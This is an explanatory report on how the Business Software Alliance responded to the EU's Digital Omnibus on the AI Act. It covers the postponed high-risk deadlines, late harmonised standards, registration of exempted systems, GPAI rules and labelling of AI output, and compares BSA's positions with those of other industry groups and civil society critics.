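# BSA | The Software Alliance's Response to the EU Digital Omnibus on the AI Act

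## BSA, the AI Act's deadlines and the Commission's proposal

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association of companies that make software for other businesses, and it lobbies governments in the United States, Europe and Asia. In 2025 and 2026 it lobbied over changes to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), or AI Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. The Omnibus proposed to postpone the Act's heaviest duties and trim several others. BSA welcomed it the same day in a statement titled *Digital Omnibus Moves EU Digital Regulation in the Right Direction* (2025), then asked the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, to go further. When Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in May 2026, BSA called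 the result a disappointment.

### Who BSA represents

The group called itself "BSA | The Software Alliance" for more than a decade. In January 2025 it announced a return to its original name (BSA, 2025). Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, said the change would help clarify that the group speaks for enterprise software companies.

In a July 2026 letter to the US Senate, BSA (2026) listed 44 members. Among them, OpenAI and Cohere are mainly AI developers. Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Databricks have released their own models alongside their other products, while SAP, ServiceNow, Workday and Zoom build AI into business software. Siemens Industry Software, Dassault Systèmes and PTC sell to manufacturers. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic are not on the list. BSA's (2026) filing with the EU's data protection board a month earlier also names Akamai and Cloudflare, so the membership changes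 slightly over time.

OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024. Chon reported in *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member* (2024) that the company was trying to expand its influence in Washington at the time. Adobe reports yearly contributions or dues to BSA of $875,000.

These companies have a direct stake in the AI Act. Workday, for example, sells software for managing staff, and the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. Under the Act, most BSA members are both providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them at work.

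### How the AI Act works and when it was to start

The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk AI systems are legal but subject to the Act's heaviest duties.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, hiring or law enforcement. The second is to be part of a product that is covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives medical devices, radio equipment and toys as examples. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, but they apply to products in Section B, such as aircraft, mainly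 through sectoral laws.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and documentation, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider may conclude that a system in an Annex III area is exempt from these duties because it is not high-risk, for instance if it only does narrow or preparatory tasks. Under the original Act, the provider could rely on that judgement but had to list the system in a public EU database.

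Article 50 sets a lower tier of duties, which concern labelling. Providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and deployers must disclose certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. Most other AI systems face very few obligations. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products, have separate rules.

The legislators staggered the Act's start dates. The bans applied from February 2025 and the GPAI rules from August 2025. The Annex III and labelling duties were to follow on 2 August 2026, and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2027. When the Commission published the AI Omnibus, the largest part of the Act was due to apply in less than nine months.

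### Why the 2026 date was hard to meet

The Act states in fairly general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow the standards. If a company does, the law presumes that its system complies, and public authorities have the burden of proving otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

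Without standards, a company can still comply, but it is slower and riskier because the company has to work out for itself what "robust" means for, say, a tool that ranks job applicants, and then defend its answer. Some of the product safety laws listed in Annex I also let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements. If neither exists, the manufacturer has to pay for an outside assessment.

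The standards were late almost from the beginning. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023, before the Act was final. In August 2024 Brandstätter reported in *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* (2024) that the original deadline of 30 April 2025 would probably slip by about eight months. The following April the standards bodies said the work would run into 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025). Two months later the Commission issued a new request that still set a deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks away. In that request, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), it acknowledged "significant delays" and listed ten areas that needed standards.

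In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the standards. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed standards to skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target, after the Annex III duties were due to begin.

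After a standard is published, the Commission must still review it and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before the presumption of compliance takes effect. The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, three days before the original start date. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October. On 2 August 2026, companies would therefore have had no standard with legal effect in any of the ten areas.

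The European Commission's second reason for delay was that member states were slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess systems. Together, the facts make a fairly strong case for moving the 2026 date. They are much less help in deciding how far to move it, and they don't bear on whether the duties themselves needed to change.

### The call for evidence

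The Commission collected views on both matters through a call for evidence that ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and covered data and cybersecurity law as well as AI. It received 513 responses. In *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission linked the exercise to a wider target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. BSA sent its recommendations in October 2025.

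*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that most respondents wanted some kind of simplification. Several business representatives asked for a new timeline for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. Smaller companies mostly wanted support tools, guidance and simpler ways to comply rather than changes in the law.

The Commission published the proposal 36 days after the call closed. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no real policy options to compare. It did publish a staff paper with cost estimates.

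### The new timetable

The Commission's main proposal was to start the high-risk duties after it adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" existed. The duties would begin six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If the decision came late or never, they would begin anyway on two fixed dates.

| Duties | Original start | Start under the proposal |
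|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Machine-readable marking, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | No change |

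If the Commission had declared the support ready on 1 March 2027, Annex III duties would have started on 1 September 2027 and Annex I duties on 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected Annex III systems, because the fixed date would have arrived first. The longest possible delay was sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I.

The proposal tied the deadlines to standards only loosely. The Commission wrote that the support "may include" harmonised standards, its own substitute specifications, and guidelines. It could therefore have decided that guidelines were enough and started the countdown to the deadlines while most standards were still missing. Companies would also have had to plan without knowing the date, and could have had as little as six months' notice. BSA nonetheless praised the link to standards in its first statement. The final law removes this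 uncertainty by applying the duties from the two outer dates, as Loyens & Loeff report in *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

Any delay would give companies more time and also increase the number of systems that may never have to comply, because the Act has a grace period for existing systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The Commission kept this rule, tied it to the new start dates, and explained that one unit sold in time would cover every later unit of the same type and model. So a hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk duties for as long as its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because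 business software changes all the time and much depends on which changes regulators treat as significant.

### The other changes

The extra time for labelling covered only providers' duty to build machine-readable marking into generative systems, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Deployers who had to disclose AI-generated content got no extension.

The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register exempted systems in the public database. A provider who judged that its system in an Annex III area was not high-risk would still have to write down its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities could ask to see them. The Commission considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. But the provider makes that judgement itself, and without a register an authority would have to learn of the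 system some other way before it could ask for the reasons.

AI literacy is a smaller subject but accounts for most of the projected savings. The original Act obliges all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough for their work. Under the Commission's proposal, the Commission and the member states would only "encourage" this, while deployers of high-risk systems would keep their separate training duties. Niestadt estimates that this change would save €222.75 million, out of a yearly total of up to €429.5 million for the proposal, and that the new timetable would save €68 million to €204 million. The proposal gives a slightly different total of €297.2 million to €433.2 million.

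Another amendment concerned special-category data, which is sensitive personal data such as health or ethnic origin. A developer may need to know people's ethnicity to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing such data. The Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to all AI systems and models. Companies could use the exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, was inadequate, nobody outside the company had access to the sensitive data, and they deleted that data once they had corrected the bias. BSA also singled out this change for praise.

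Providers of high-risk systems must also follow a written plan for monitoring how their systems perform after sale. The Act requires the Commission to prescribe a template for that plan. The proposal would keep the plan compulsory but replace the template with Commission guidance. It would also give companies somewhat larger than small and medium-sized firms some of those firms' privileges, including simpler documentation and lower caps on fines.

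Finally, the Commission proposed to move much of the enforcement from national authorities to its own AI Office. The Office would have sole charge of any AI system that runs on a GPAI model from the same company, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Systems in Annex I products would stay with the sectoral authorities. An OpenAI product that runs on an OpenAI model would therefore come under the AI Office, while a similar product that a BSA member builds on OpenAI's model would generally come under national authorities. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy.

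Unless Parliament and the Council passed the amendments before 2 August 2026, the original Annex III duties would start on that day, even if the standards were not ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

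## What BSA supported and what more it asked for

BSA objected to the AI Act's timetable before the AI Omnibus, starting with the rules for general-purpose models. By April 2026 it also wanted changes to the high-risk category and to the labelling of AI output. It made some of these requests alone and others in a joint statement with 14 other associations.

### General-purpose models

The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission had published its guidelines on who had to follow them 15 days earlier, on 18 July. On 1 August, BSA (2025) complained that before the guidelines came out, many companies had no way of knowing whether the duties covered them. It also objected to the lack of a grace period and asked the Commission to allow for the short notice when enforcing the rules.

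The lack of a grace period mattered only for new models. Article 111 gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. But a company that planned to release a model that August had about two weeks to find out whether it counted as a GPAI provider under the Act.

BSA disliked the definition as well as the timing. The guidelines rely on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The Commission raised the threshold from 10²² floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in the draft to 10²³ in the final version, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The model must also be able to produce language, or turn text into images or video.

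BSA argued that the Commission would have to keep updating any such number as the technology changed, so companies couldn't plan around it. The tenfold rise between the draft and final version gives this some support. Commenting on the draft in May 2025, BSA (2025) had instead proposed testing whether a model's core capabilities pose the significant risks the Act is meant to cover. A company that adapts someone else's model would become a provider only if its changes significantly increased those capabilities and risks. For example, BSA thought a company that adjusts a model to filter emails shouldn't have the same duties as the developer of a large public-facing model.

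A capability test would follow risk more closely than a compute threshold does, but it would be harder to apply, because someone has to decide which capabilities count and how to measure them. A developer can estimate its compute before training, but it may not know what a model can do until training is over. BSA's statement didn't propose a way to measure capabilities, so it isn't clear that companies would have had more certainty.

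### From the October submission to the November welcome

On 14 October 2025, BSA answered the Commission's call for evidence with a response that covered much more than AI. BSA (2025) argued that the EU had passed digital laws so quickly that their requirements overlap and sometimes contradict one another. Besides the AI Act and the Data Act, it named three cybersecurity laws: NIS2 (essential services), DORA (finance) and the Cyber Resilience Act (products with digital components).

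The submission has five "pillars":

- consistency across laws, so that related laws fit together
- less overlap, so that a company doesn't have to prove the same thing twice
- proportionality and differentiation, so that duties fit the risk and the company
- co-regulation and dialogue, in which regulators work out detailed rules with industry
- priorities for particular sectors

BSA's public summary lists these headings without the recommendations under them and doesn't name any article of the AI Act that BSA wanted changed.

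BSA's statement of 19 November was just as broad. It welcomed a single point for reporting cyber incidents, stronger protection of trade secrets and more flexibility in the rules on switching cloud providers, all of which are in the general Digital Omnibus, not the AI proposal. On AI, it highlighted the dates linked to standards and the wider use of special-category data. Thomas Boué, who heads BSA's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the Commission's steps would provide "more predictable implementation pathways", but that the rules needed further refinement to be workable for enterprise software providers.

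### The January position paper

BSA set out the refinements it wanted in a position paper of 28 January 2026. In the paper's one-paragraph public summary, BSA (2026) endorses more flexible monitoring of systems after sale, voluntary codes of practice for GPAI models and clearer legal bases for processing data. It also recommends improvements to "transitional periods, high-risk AI designations, and disclosure obligations", but the summary doesn't include the wording or dates BSA wanted.

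Transitional periods set how long a company has to comply after a duty takes effect. High-risk designations determine which systems are subject to the heavy duties. Disclosure obligations cover what companies must tell people about their use of AI, and are mainly in Article 50 of the AI Act.

BSA also asked for changes beyond the Commission's text. It repeated its request for a capability-based approach to general-purpose AI models, and asked for better alignment with cybersecurity law and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It also wanted "a risk-based approach to retroactive compliance".

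Retroactive compliance, which means applying new duties to products already released, can be expensive. For instance, the provider of a model trained in 2023 may have to reconstruct records of its training data that nobody kept at the time. Under a risk-based approach, older products that pose serious risks would have to meet the new duties, while others would get more time or an exemption.

The Act already exempts most older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly, but all older GPAI models must comply by August 2027. BSA's idea might therefore have made the most difference to GPAI models, though it is unclear from the summary which rules BSA had in mind.

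### Which systems count as high-risk

BSA explained its views on high-risk designations more fully in July 2025, when it told the Commission that a system's intended purpose should decide whether it is high-risk (BSA, 2025). It said a cybersecurity tool, for example, shouldn't be high-risk just because it processes sensitive inputs. It also said regulators shouldn't assume that a business tool is high-risk, or treat it as a GPAI model, just because it can do several tasks.

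BSA also asked for a definition of "substantial modification" that would cover intentional changes to a system's purpose or core capabilities that materially increase foreseeable risks. The Act's preamble equates a substantial modification with the significant design change that ends an older system's exemption. The narrower the definition, the longer a hiring tool from 2027 could receive updates without having to meet the high-risk duties.

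BSA went further in March 2026, in its response to the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. The review looks at the cumulative effect of existing legislation, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). BSA published *The EU Should Go Further in Simplifying Digital Rules* (2026) on 11 March, the day the consultation closed. It argued that human oversight should count when regulators decide whether a system is high-risk. BSA reasoned that if a person reviews the output and keeps the final decision, the system is only a support tool and the risk is lower.

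Under the Act, human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk. BSA's approach would instead make it a reason not to classify a system as high-risk, so the other duties would no longer apply either.

BSA's statement gives no test for whether oversight is "meaningful", which can determine how much harm the software's mistakes do. Suppose an employer uses software to rank 500 job applicants and a recruiter makes the final choice. A bad ranking may do little harm if the recruiter reads every application, but if the recruiter reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480, and the recruiter can't correct a mistake about any of them.

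The rest of the response was about cybersecurity. BSA again welcomed the single reporting point but said companies still faced different definitions, deadlines and audits under the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and DORA. It wanted "reporting once" to mean one report under one set of definitions and deadlines.

### Labelling AI output

Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content but doesn't specify how. The Commission was preparing a voluntary code of practice on how to do this, along with guidelines. BSA (2026) commented on the first draft of the code on 18 February, warning that it risked going beyond the Act. Five days later, BSA (2026) published a statement in which Hadrien Valembois, a policy director at the association, said, "The Code should facilitate compliance with the AI Act, not expand it."

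In a paper of 7 April, BSA (2026) wrote that the second draft of the code was better, but it still wanted the code to exclude all business-to-business, internal and industrial uses. It argued that Article 50 exists to protect people, especially consumers, from deception, and that companies that buy AI software know what they are buying and have contracts and sector rules to protect them.

This argument is convincing for an AI-written summary of a maintenance log that never leaves the factory, but less so for advertising images that a company makes with business software, because the public sees them. BSA's general recommendation doesn't separate the two cases, although its comments on detection tools do single out content that stays in closed professional settings. An exclusion from the code would also have limited legal effect, since the code is voluntary and Article 50 would still apply.

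BSA asked the Commission to leave software code out altogether, arguing that software development strips out metadata and defeats watermarks. Programmers' tools reformat generated code automatically, and developers then rewrite parts of it, merge it with code written by people, translate it into other programming languages and compress it for release.

BSA also objected that if an expert substantially changes an AI draft and the mark stays on, the mark no longer describes the final product accurately. One of its examples was radiotherapy planning, where AI outlines areas on a medical image and a specialist corrects them. BSA wanted the code to confirm that marks need not remain after such a review.

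BSA also asked for an explicit exclusion of duties on model developers. It was concerned that a company building a product on another firm's model could comply only if that firm cooperated. The exclusion would free model developers from the code, but it wouldn't necessarily help companies that build on their models. Some text watermarks work by adjusting the model's choice of words as it writes, which a company that only rents access to the model usually can't do itself.

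BSA also objected to a measure under which signatories would offer free tools for detecting marked content. It said Article 50(2) requires detectable marks but doesn't require each provider to run a detector, and that attackers could use a public detector to test small edits until the mark disappeared. BSA was separately concerned about tools that try to recognise AI content without any mark, because they make mistakes and could lead an employer to reject a genuine CV.

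BSA wanted AI agents to be covered only by the Article 50(1) duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, not by a duty to mark their output. It also advised against requiring an icon before further research, citing a study in which labels such as "AI generated" produced negative reactions in the United States and positive ones in Mexico and Brazil.

### The negotiations and the joint statement

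While BSA was commenting on the code, the Council adopted its negotiating position on the AI Omnibus on 13 March 2026, and two European Parliament committees adopted theirs on 18 March, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The same day as the committee vote, BSA warned in *EU AI Simplification Risks Missing the Mark* (2026) that Parliament and the Council were diluting the Commission's proposal. Valembois criticised "blanket requirements that simply add red tape without value", but the statement didn't identify any.

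On 7 April, BSA sent recommendations for the trilogue, the three-way negotiation on the final text. According to its summary, BSA (2026) supported "clear compliance timelines", simpler monitoring after sale and alignment with sectoral laws. It asked again for better transitional periods and data-processing provisions. It also opposed additions that would expand duties along the AI value chain, from model developer to system provider to deployer. The summary doesn't specify which additions.

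Three days later, BSA and 14 other associations made more specific requests in a *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The signatories included CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies; the German internet association eco; the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU; and the European carmakers' association. Together, the signatories represent a much wider group of companies than BSA does, so their requests don't necessarily reflect BSA's own priorities.

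Labelling took up the most space. The signatories wanted to keep the Commission's six-month grace period for machine-readable marking and change it in three ways:

- It would last 12 months, which for existing systems means until 2 August 2027.
- It would cover new systems as well as those on the market before 2 August 2026.
- It would also apply to Article 50(4), under which deployers disclose deepfakes and certain other content.

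The signatories reasoned that companies couldn't prepare for duties while the code and guidelines were unfinished. BSA had made the same point about GPAI models the previous August. The timing was again tight, because BSA expected the guidelines by June, according to its paper on the code, about two months before the duties would start. The case for covering new systems is fairly strong, because a product launched in September 2026 would depend on the same late guidance as one launched in July. But a grace period for both old and new systems amounts to a general postponement, and the public would have had no legal right to a label on most deepfakes for up to a year.

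The signatories also recommended "returning to the Commission's proposal" to end the registration of exempted systems, which they considered a disproportionate burden on companies and authorities. Their wording suggests that registration was one of the requirements BSA had in mind in its March warning. BSA didn't mention registration in its own public summaries from January and April.

The signatories backed an amendment from Parliament to move Section A of Annex I into Section B, which would apply the high-risk duties to products such as medical devices and toys mainly through sectoral laws. They said this would avoid duplication and give manufacturers one clear route to approval, while keeping safety standards high. In its trilogue summary, BSA supports "alignment with sectoral legislation", which is compatible with the amendment but much less specific.

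BSA fully supported proposals to add a ban on AI systems used to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to the Commission's text. It asked only that the ban be consistent with the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices.

### From standards-linked dates to fixed ones

In November BSA praised the Commission for tying the high-risk dates to standards, but in April it signed a joint statement welcoming fixed dates. By then, both Parliament and the Council had replaced the Commission's mechanism with set deadlines, as Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes. The joint statement cites legal certainty, regulatory efficiency and predictability as reasons for fixed dates. BSA's trilogue summary also supports "clear compliance timelines" but doesn't explain the change in position.

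The change had little downside for BSA's members. The new dates were the latest possible under the Commission's proposal, so companies kept the longest delay and no longer risked an earlier start at six months' notice. Their protection against late standards stayed the same, because the Commission's outer dates would have applied whether or not the standards were ready.

CCIA Europe had made this argument from the start. In *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (January 2026), it called the Commission's mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and said that six months' notice was too short. It asked for the same two outer dates that Parliament and the Council later chose.

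### How BSA compares with other associations

Other associations asked for more than BSA did on several points. The table separates the requests in the joint statement from BSA's own, as far as BSA's published papers and summaries show them.

| Subject | BSA alone | Joint statement | CCIA Europe | eco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | Linked to standards (November), "clear" timelines (April) | Fixed | Fixed | Linked to standards, with up to 24 months to comply |
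| GPAI models | Capability test | No request | No delay requested | Include in the delay |
| Labelling | Exclude business uses and software code from the code of practice | 12-month grace period, including new systems and Article 50(4) | Same grace period; postpone marking of text; exempt software code | Postpone text watermarking; exempt software code |
| Registration of exempted systems | Not mentioned | Remove | Not mentioned | Remove |

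BSA and eco differ most on GPAI models. In its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2 March 2026), eco called for the delay to cover GPAI models as well as high-risk systems, since many models become components of those systems. The GPAI duties had already applied for seven months, so a delay would have suspended them. In its January summary, BSA asked for a different way of regulating GPAI models but not for a pause.

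The German association also thought six or twelve months was too little time for companies to prepare once standards were available, and proposed up to 24. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the support was ready, a 24-month period would have delayed the Annex III duties until March 2029, well past the latest date the Commission had proposed. Yet five weeks after publishing this position, the association signed the joint statement welcoming fixed dates.

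CCIA Europe wanted to extend the relief for smaller companies, such as simpler documentation, to companies of every size, because a system's risk depends on its use, not its provider's size. It also wanted to let providers decide whether a data protection assessment under the GDPR could replace the AI Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights. BSA's request for "better alignment with the GDPR" may include something similar, but its summary doesn't include that detail.

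DIGITALEUROPE, another technology association that didn't sign the joint statement, saw the delay mainly as a way to gain time for larger changes. In its February paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), it described the proposal as "a necessary pause to enable real simplification" and complained that the debate had missed the core issue. CCIA Europe was more concerned about timing. It suggested that if the talks dragged on, the Commission should put the new deadlines in a separate proposal, so that disputes over the other amendments couldn't hold them up past August 2026.

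## What critics objected to and where the two sides part

Civil rights groups, consumer organisations and the EU's data protection authorities objected to parts of the AI Omnibus. None of the civil society papers discussed here names BSA. The groups were responding to the Commission's proposal and to industry's demands in general. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) cites three trade associations, Bitkom, BusinessEurope and ITI. But BSA backed or requested much of what the critics opposed, so the two cases can still be compared.

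### The critics and their aims

Liberties (the Civil Liberties Union for Europe), a network of 21 national civil liberties groups, answered the same call for evidence as BSA in October 2025, a month before the proposal came out. It considered the AI Act's protections modest to begin with and expected simplification to leave companies with fewer checks and wider loopholes. It argued that, in the meantime, companies could put many AI systems on the market without the assessments the Act requires. The human rights group WITNESS similarly warned against any simplification that might cause new delays in its *Submission to Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* (2025).

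The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) represents more than 40 national consumer groups. Its *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) opposed most of the main changes but welcomed a stronger AI Office, provided the Office got enough staff and money. BEUC also objected to giving companies with up to 750 employees the privileges of smaller firms, because a company of that size can sell a recruitment or credit-scoring system that affects very large numbers of people. CCIA Europe had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same point, that every company should get the relief.

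Forty organisations, including Liberties, went further in Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter published shortly before the trilogue. They asked legislators to reject the AI Omnibus altogether, partly because the Commission had not produced an impact assessment. The Commission's reason for skipping one, that it had no real options to compare, is weak. Niestadt points out that EU guidelines require an assessment whenever the Commission can choose between policy options. Parliament and the Council soon found several. Both preferred fixed dates and a simplified register, and Parliament wanted a shorter grace period for marking. An assessment might not have supported the critics, but it could have provided evidence on questions where both sides had very little.

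The data protection authorities were more moderate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply and welcomed EU-level "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. But they wanted to keep the duties on registration and AI literacy, restrict the use of sensitive data and keep any delay as short as possible.

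### Delay

Everyone agreed that the standards were late, but they disagreed about who was to blame. Liberties and BEUC both held industry mainly responsible. Liberties cites research by Corporate Europe Observatory, which studies lobbying, as evidence that industry influenced the standards, not that it delayed them. BEUC's source is an open letter from opponents of the delay. The records of the CEN and CENELEC committees would be better evidence, since they might show who asked for changes and how long each draft waited.

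Even if large companies did slow the standards, it wouldn't follow that the deadline should stay. Many companies that have to comply had no part in drafting the standards. The Commission's other reason for delay was that member states were slow to appoint their authorities, which industry doesn't control. The EDPB and EDPS accepted both reasons as objective, according to National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026).

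The authorities instead asked whether every duty had to be postponed, and suggested keeping the original date for some, such as transparency. This seems to be the critics' best argument on timing, because some high-risk duties don't depend on technical standards. Under Article 26 of the Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system to help choose between job applicants has to tell them so. The employer doesn't need an engineering standard to write that notice, yet the proposal postponed this duty with the rest. BEUC argued that without such notices, people may not realise that AI played a part in a decision, so they can't ask for an explanation or complain. BSA gives no separate reason in its public summaries for postponing such duties.

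Liberties also argued that any delay penalises providers that took the Act seriously. This is plausible, since a firm that prepared its documentation for August 2026 has to compete for up to sixteen more months with firms that put off the expense. But the loss is easy to overstate. The firm will need much of the same documentation in December 2027, so it loses only the benefit of waiting. Neither Liberties nor BEUC gives figures, but a survey of what companies had spent by November 2025 would show how large the loss was. BEUC points out that some of industry also opposed the delay, such as the TIC Council, which represents certification companies. Those companies sell assessments, however, so they have a commercial reason to want the duties sooner.

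The effect on systems sold before the new date is more serious because it can outlast the delay. A later start brings more systems under the Act's exemption for existing systems. The EDPB and EDPS raised this problem, according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*. BEUC opposed both the delay and the longer grace period in its recommendations for the trilogue.

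The legislators could have postponed the duties but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. A hiring tool launched in 2027 would then have had until December 2027 to comply, with no exemption afterwards. Industry would probably have objected to the cost of changing finished products, since BSA (2026) had asked for a "risk-based approach to retroactive compliance". That objection is weaker for a product launched in 2027, three years after the Act became law, than for one built in 2022. How much the cut-off matters depends on how many systems companies launch between August 2026 and December 2027 and how many of them they later redesign. The EU database won't provide those numbers, because exempt older systems don't have to register.

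The two sides came closer together on the form of the delay. BEUC wanted any extension to be unconditional and non-renewable, so that companies couldn't use late standards to win another one. That fits the fixed dates that BSA and its co-signatories came to support. Denmark and Ireland also preferred fixed dates, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), and Denmark wanted the Commission's guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Niestadt reports that European telecoms companies, however, still wanted the high-risk rules to start one year after the standards were in place.

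### Exempted systems and the public register

Liberties and BSA disagree most directly about software that supports a human decision. Liberties warned that ranking and scoring tools could avoid proper oversight if the EU weakened the test of whether a system materially influences a decision. BSA wanted human oversight to count towards a lower risk classification. Data on how often recruiters overrule a ranking, and whether they notice its mistakes, would help to settle this, but Liberties offers none.

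Providers apply the test to their own products, whichever version is used. BEUC and more than 100 other organisations called this self-assessment a loophole in October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. According to BEUC, the legislators added the duty to register exempted systems as a minimum safeguard. The Commission's proposal would have removed that duty and relied on providers' own written reasons.

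The critics thought this was not enough. BEUC argued that without a register, neither authorities nor the public could see how often companies used the exemption, or in which sectors and countries. Consumer groups would also find it harder to bring collective legal claims. The EDPB and EDPS warned of an "undesirable incentive" to claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. Companies could also claim exemptions by mistake. When Liberties wrote its submission, the Commission had not yet explained key terms such as "narrow procedural task", one of the grounds for exemption.

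BSA and the other signatories of the joint statement thought registration was too burdensome. The German AI association KIBV welcomed its removal, which it had long advocated (KIBV, 2026). BEUC replied that registering takes very little extra work because providers have to document their reasoning anyway.

The Commission's estimates support BEUC here. Niestadt gives no separate figure for registration, but at the upper estimate, AI literacy, the new timetable and the relief for medium-sized firms (€2.5 million) account for all but €0.25 million of the total yearly saving. The Commission's proposal has a slightly higher total, which leaves about €4 million, or roughly 1%. So unless the Commission left registration out of its calculation, the saving is very small compared with the loss of a public check.

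The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, broadly backed the AI Omnibus, but it too had doubts about this change. It wanted providers to register exempted systems or notify national authorities of them where necessary.

Parliament and the Council both restored the register in a simpler form. The Amnesty International letter welcomed this but objected that entries would no longer include the reason for the exemption or the countries where the system was on sale. Authorities may not miss the reasons much, since they can request the full documentation once they know a system exists. Journalists and consumer groups can't request it, so an entry without reasons is much less useful to them.

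The register's value depends on how often providers wrongly exempt themselves. Authorities could estimate this by checking a random sample of exempted systems, but they would need a list of those systems to sample from, which is another argument for the register.

### Labelling

Liberties wanted no gap in the enforcement of Article 50, and BEUC wanted labelling to start on the original date. BEUC argued that people can't judge how reliable content is if they don't know that AI made it, especially in advertising, influencer marketing and disinformation. Liberties had partly conceded industry's argument that the guidance was unfinished, writing in October that the requirements were "fairly seen as lacking clarity" that the guidelines would provide.

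The case for more time is much stronger for machine-readable marking than for deepfake disclosure. To mark content in machine-readable form, a provider may have to rebuild part of its product. Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025), in *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*, describe this as retrofitting existing systems with watermarks, metadata or other digital tags. A provider that picks the wrong technique before the guidelines come out may have to do the work twice. But a company that publishes a deepfake advertisement can usually disclose it with a caption.

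The Commission's proposal gave extra time only for marking, so BEUC's description of a "suspension of labelling obligations" was too broad. That description better fits the joint statement's later request, which would also have postponed the duty to disclose deepfakes.

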